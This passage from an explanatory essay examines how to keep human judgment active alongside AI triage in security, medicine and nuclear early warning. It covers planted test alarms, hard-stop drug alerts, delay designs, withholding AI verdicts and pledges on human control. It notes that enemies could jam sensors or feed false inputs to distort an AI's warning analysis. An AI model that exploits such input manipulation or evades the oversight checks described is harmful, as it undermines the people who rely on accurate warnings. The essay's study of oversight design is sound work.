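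Extra evidence also takes time to read, so a warning display probably needs a few comparisons that an officer can understand at a glance, with the full data available underneath.

### Fictional threats in real baggage

Airport screeners look for bombs and guns that almost never appear. Many airports therefore use *threat image projection*, software that inserts a stored X-ray image of a weapon into the image of a real passenger's bag. Screeners who find the weapon learn immediately that it was fictional. Many countries require the system, according to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* At many airports under European Union rules, screeners who find too few of the fictional threats must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

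*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports experiments in which planted targets helped people find more real targets of the same kind, with hardly any more false alarms. The planted targets seemed to work by making people expect such targets more often and look toward similar shapes. A screener who keeps finding planted images of pistols may therefore not get much better at finding an unfamiliar kind of bomb.

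The fictional threats also have to look real. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 images from one European airport. They judged that 34% of the images contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems appeared in 65% of the images in which the software had placed a threat among loose items in a tray, but only 8% of those with a threat inside a bag. Screeners at the airport normally found 88% of the fictional threats, but they could learn to spot the flaws, and that rate would then overstate how well they find real weapons.

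An organization could use the same method to keep people alert to a triage filter's mistakes. It could occasionally give a low score to an alarm it knows is real and see whether the analyst notices. In computer security, this would take a few minutes of work.

In missile warning, it would be reckless to run simulated attacks as tests on the live system, where one caused the false alarm of November 1979. Even if the software always identified each test within a minute, officers would soon learn that an attack on the screen was almost certainly a test. They can practice on a separate simulator, where instructors can also show them an AI failing, but that does less to keep them alert during an ordinary shift.

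### A drug alert that was hard to override

A randomized trial by Strom and colleagues (2010) at two Philadelphia hospitals provides the clearest measurement of the harm friction can cause. Warfarin prevents blood clots, and patients who take it with a common antibiotic, trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, are much more likely to bleed. The hospitals' ordering software already detected the combination. Penn Medicine, which runs the hospitals, says alert fatigue can lead doctors to ignore warnings about such combinations.

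The researchers randomly assigned almost 2,000 clinicians to either the usual procedure, which involved a pharmacist, or a "nearly hard stop". The nearly hard stop blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs. They counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes.

Clinicians dropped the order 111 of the 194 times the new alert appeared (57.2%), compared with 13.5% of the time under the usual procedure. At the usual rate they would have dropped about 26, so the alert led them to drop roughly 85 more. But it delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs immediately. The university's ethics board stopped the trial after about six months, although none of the four came to harm.

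The alert delayed about one treatment for every 21 orders it changed. We can't tell from this ratio whether the alert did more good than harm, because the trial counted orders and did not measure how many patients avoided bleeding. But the delays do show that a check can work as intended and still hurt people for whom the usual rule is wrong. Some patients, including some with HIV, have good reasons to take both drugs.

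The ethics board had originally rejected the study because it considered the new alert so obviously effective that giving other clinicians the usual procedure would be unethical. The researchers found the side effects only because they tested the alert and monitored what happened to patients.

This kind of friction also becomes less effective if people encounter it too often. TechTarget describes a review of hard stops in medicine that included one study in which staff accepted the alerts, probably because there were few of them. AI triage could help by choosing the few cases that warrant an interruption. But the interruptions would then occur only where the AI was uncertain, so they wouldn't catch errors it made with high confidence.

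### Slowing down when the data look strange

The "default-to-delay" design that Nazir and Imtiaz favor would slow a nuclear warning system down when its inputs are unusual. They compare this with what Petrov did in 1983, but he declared the alarm false without waiting until the radars could provide evidence.

A real attack would also be unusual, so a program that slows down for unfamiliar data would probably slow down during both real attacks and false alarms. It could be wrong to assume that delays would mostly affect false alarms just because they did in peacetime.

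The harm from that delay depends heavily on a country's nuclear doctrine. The Arms Control Association's *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* explains that a country that plans to launch on warning has to keep some weapons ready to fire quickly. Jack Higgins estimates that an American president might have less than 20 minutes to decide. An automatic five-minute slowdown would take at least a quarter of that time, and missiles launched from submarines near the coast would leave the president much less time. If the president waited too long, the attack could destroy the missiles in their silos and the command system needed to order a response.

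A country that expects its submarines and other forces to survive an attack loses much less by waiting, so its *D* in the formula above is small. James Winnefeld (2019), a retired American admiral, argued in an article for the Carnegie Endowment that the present time pressure creates unacceptable risks that a president will fail to answer a real attack or will answer a false one. He proposed letting the president order a delayed response, an option he called "decide under attack". This would make friction in the warning system much easier to tolerate, provided that enough weapons and communication links survived to carry out the order.

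#### An enemy could cause the delay

An enemy who knew that strange data slowed the system might gain several minutes by jamming a satellite or feeding false signals into a network just before an attack. This is plausible, since Russian planners considered the possibility that an attack could begin with a nuclear explosion meant to blind their radars. The Federation of American Scientists warns that attackers could manipulate inputs to distort an AI's analysis of early-warning data.

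The enemy could also trigger the slowdown repeatedly in peacetime. Officers would probably get used to overriding it, much as doctors get used to dismissing drug warnings, and would then override it out of habit when a genuine anomaly occurred.

These objections are strongest against a system that withholds the warning. A better version would pass the alarm to people at once, mark it as unusual, and list which sensors had not confirmed it. The delay would apply only to irreversible steps and would end after a fixed time. Meanwhile, staff could take precautions that are easy to undo, as SAC did when it told bomber crews to start their engines. Such precautions also carry some risk, because an opponent may mistake them for preparations to attack.

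An enemy could also exploit a system that speeds up on strange data, by sending false signals to provoke a response. Most enemies have little reason to provoke a nuclear launch against themselves, but a third party might, and sunlight or a faulty chip can produce false signals by accident. For a country whose forces can survive an attack, a short, limited delay is probably the smaller risk. The case for delay is much weaker for a country that expects to lose most of its weapons if it waits.

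### Should an AI withhold its verdict?

Some designs not only slow people down but also withhold the AI's conclusion, at least for a while. An officer's judgment can expose an AI's error only if the officer has not simply adopted the AI's answer, and the experiment by Agudo and colleagues suggests that seeing a wrong answer first makes a correct judgment much less likely. In missile warning, the fact that nobody can verify the AI's score also strengthens the case for withholding it. The AI might serve officers better by showing the evidence, stating what is missing, and giving its verdict only after they have recorded their own.

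*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* makes a related argument about medicine. Doctors who leave recalling or combining facts to an AI still need to judge whether its reasoning is adequate, and the paper warns that they may stop doing so. It therefore argues that a design must preserve both the doctor's own reasoning and the doctor's monitoring of the AI.

One objection is that withholding relevant information from a competent adult is paternalistic. The officer or doctor is responsible for the decision, and a designer who hides a useful assessment has decided that they can't handle it. Hiding it may also harm the people the decision affects. In the two cases where Agudo and colleagues' AI was right, 63% of people who saw its assessment before judging got both cases right, compared with 35% of those who judged without it.

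Much of this objection disappears if people know about the rule, understand why it exists and can override it. A doctor who agrees to make a first assessment before opening the AI's report loses a minute but still gets all the information. Secretly withholding information is harder to defend. In Buçinca and colleagues' 30-second condition, the screen displayed "AI is processing the image", although the delay was part of the experiment. A hospital that did the same would be misleading staff it expected to exercise judgment.

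If an AI detects something that could be an attack or a cancer, the person on duty should learn of it immediately, even if the AI withholds its opinion about the detection. Hiding the detection to encourage independent thought would make the AI another source of misses.

People may also learn to click through. An officer who has to enter an estimate before seeing the score can type "50%" every time without considering the evidence, and the system will still record it as a judgment. Even with the deliberately awkward drug alert, clinicians reordered the drug in about 43% of cases. Some of those orders were justified, but the figures don't distinguish them from orders by people who had merely learned how to get past the alert. Reserving the extra step for rare, important cases would help, as would checking whether people's first estimates reflected the evidence.

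The most serious objection to preserving friction is that a well-calibrated AI may estimate uncertainty better than a tired officer. Petrov thought the odds were even but reported a false alarm in a firm voice. Software could have given the 50% estimate and the reasons for it at any hour, and career concerns would not have affected its output. In the first part of the heart-sound experiment, the AI was right 90% of the time and people working with it only 81%, so human involvement made the results worse. Where engineers can measure the AI's accuracy on real cases, requiring people to judge first may cause more deaths than it prevents.

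This objection is much weaker for a nuclear attack, because nobody can measure the AI's calibration there. But the officer may be badly calibrated too. The Federation of American Scientists proposes testing AI together with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, which would at least compare the AI with the people who would use it.

An AI can also express doubt without withholding anything, but a confidence score may not be enough. In the meal experiment, one of the ordinary designs showed the AI's confidence whenever the AI was uncertain, and people did not perform significantly better than with the explanation alone. A specific doubt, such as "No radar can confirm this until 12:25", lets an officer know what to check and when. An officer who sees only "62% confident" has to decide how much to trust that number.

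*AI Watchdog* cites a study in which people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when shown a partial solution than when shown no explanation, and least likely when shown a complete solution. Hiding part of the AI's reasoning is therefore not clearly better than showing all of it, and the best-supported reason for delaying the AI's verdict is to get a separate human judgment first. Delay makes sense when there is time, the person has evidence to judge from, and someone will use that judgment if it differs from the AI's.

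### Pledges to keep humans in control

Governments have made several public promises about human control of nuclear weapons. Most concern the decision to launch, while triage software would affect what leaders believe before they decide.

| Statement | Human control over using the weapons | Human control over the information beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | Yes | Yes, for actions critical to "informing" the president |
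| British, French and American paper to the UN, 2022 | Yes | Yes, in similar words, but without mentioning AI |
| US declaration on military AI, as published | Does not mention nuclear weapons | No |
| Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, November 2024 | Yes | No |
| US defense law for 2025, clause on human action | Yes | No |
| Donald Trump and Xi, November 2026, as described by a US official | For "major military actions" | Unclear |

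The 2022 American wording is the broadest. Pranay Vaddi told ChinaTalk that the United States then spent about two years seeking a similar statement from China and got a much simpler one, in which Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Nazir and Imtiaz point out that the agreement leaves AI in the systems that precede the decision "entirely unaddressed", and Shanahan notes that it is not binding.

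Negotiators and drafters have sometimes dropped the broader wording. According to Shanahan, an early version of the State Department's declaration on military AI included the promise about "informing and executing" nuclear decisions, but the published version did not. The 2025 defense law, which the Federation of American Scientists quotes, protects the principle of "positive human actions" in executing a president's decision, so an AI could sort every warning the president received without violating that clause.

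The newest statement came out of a meeting between Trump and Xi in Shenzhen, which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described on November 20, 2026 (Lawder and Chiacu, 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him as saying that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". SI is superintelligence, the Trump administration's preferred term for advanced AI. Bessent added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

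The phrase "any military decisions" could cover a filter that selects which missile tracks an officer sees. But the phrase about major actions points to the final step, and a government that wanted to automate its warning system could easily adopt that reading. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted a week later that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* that the two leaders had already agreed in September to create one. The channel would help with a false alarm only if officials could use it within minutes.

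Chris McGuire, who told ChinaTalk that he suggested the American policy while at the White House in 2021, wants such promises to leave room for AI in early warning. A promise could still cover warning systems without banning AI from them. It could require that officers can see each sensor's data without going through the AI, that the system keeps whatever the AI filters out, and that leaders know which parts of an assessment came from AI.

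The word "informing" doesn't guarantee any of this, because an officer who merely approved an AI's summary could honestly report having been involved. Other countries also could not easily check compliance, because each military's use of AI is, according to Vaddi, a well-kept secret. A government can still impose such rules on its own forces without a treaty. Shanahan, for example, proposes that American security leaders require explicit disclosure whenever generative AI contributed to an assessment used in planning nuclear options.
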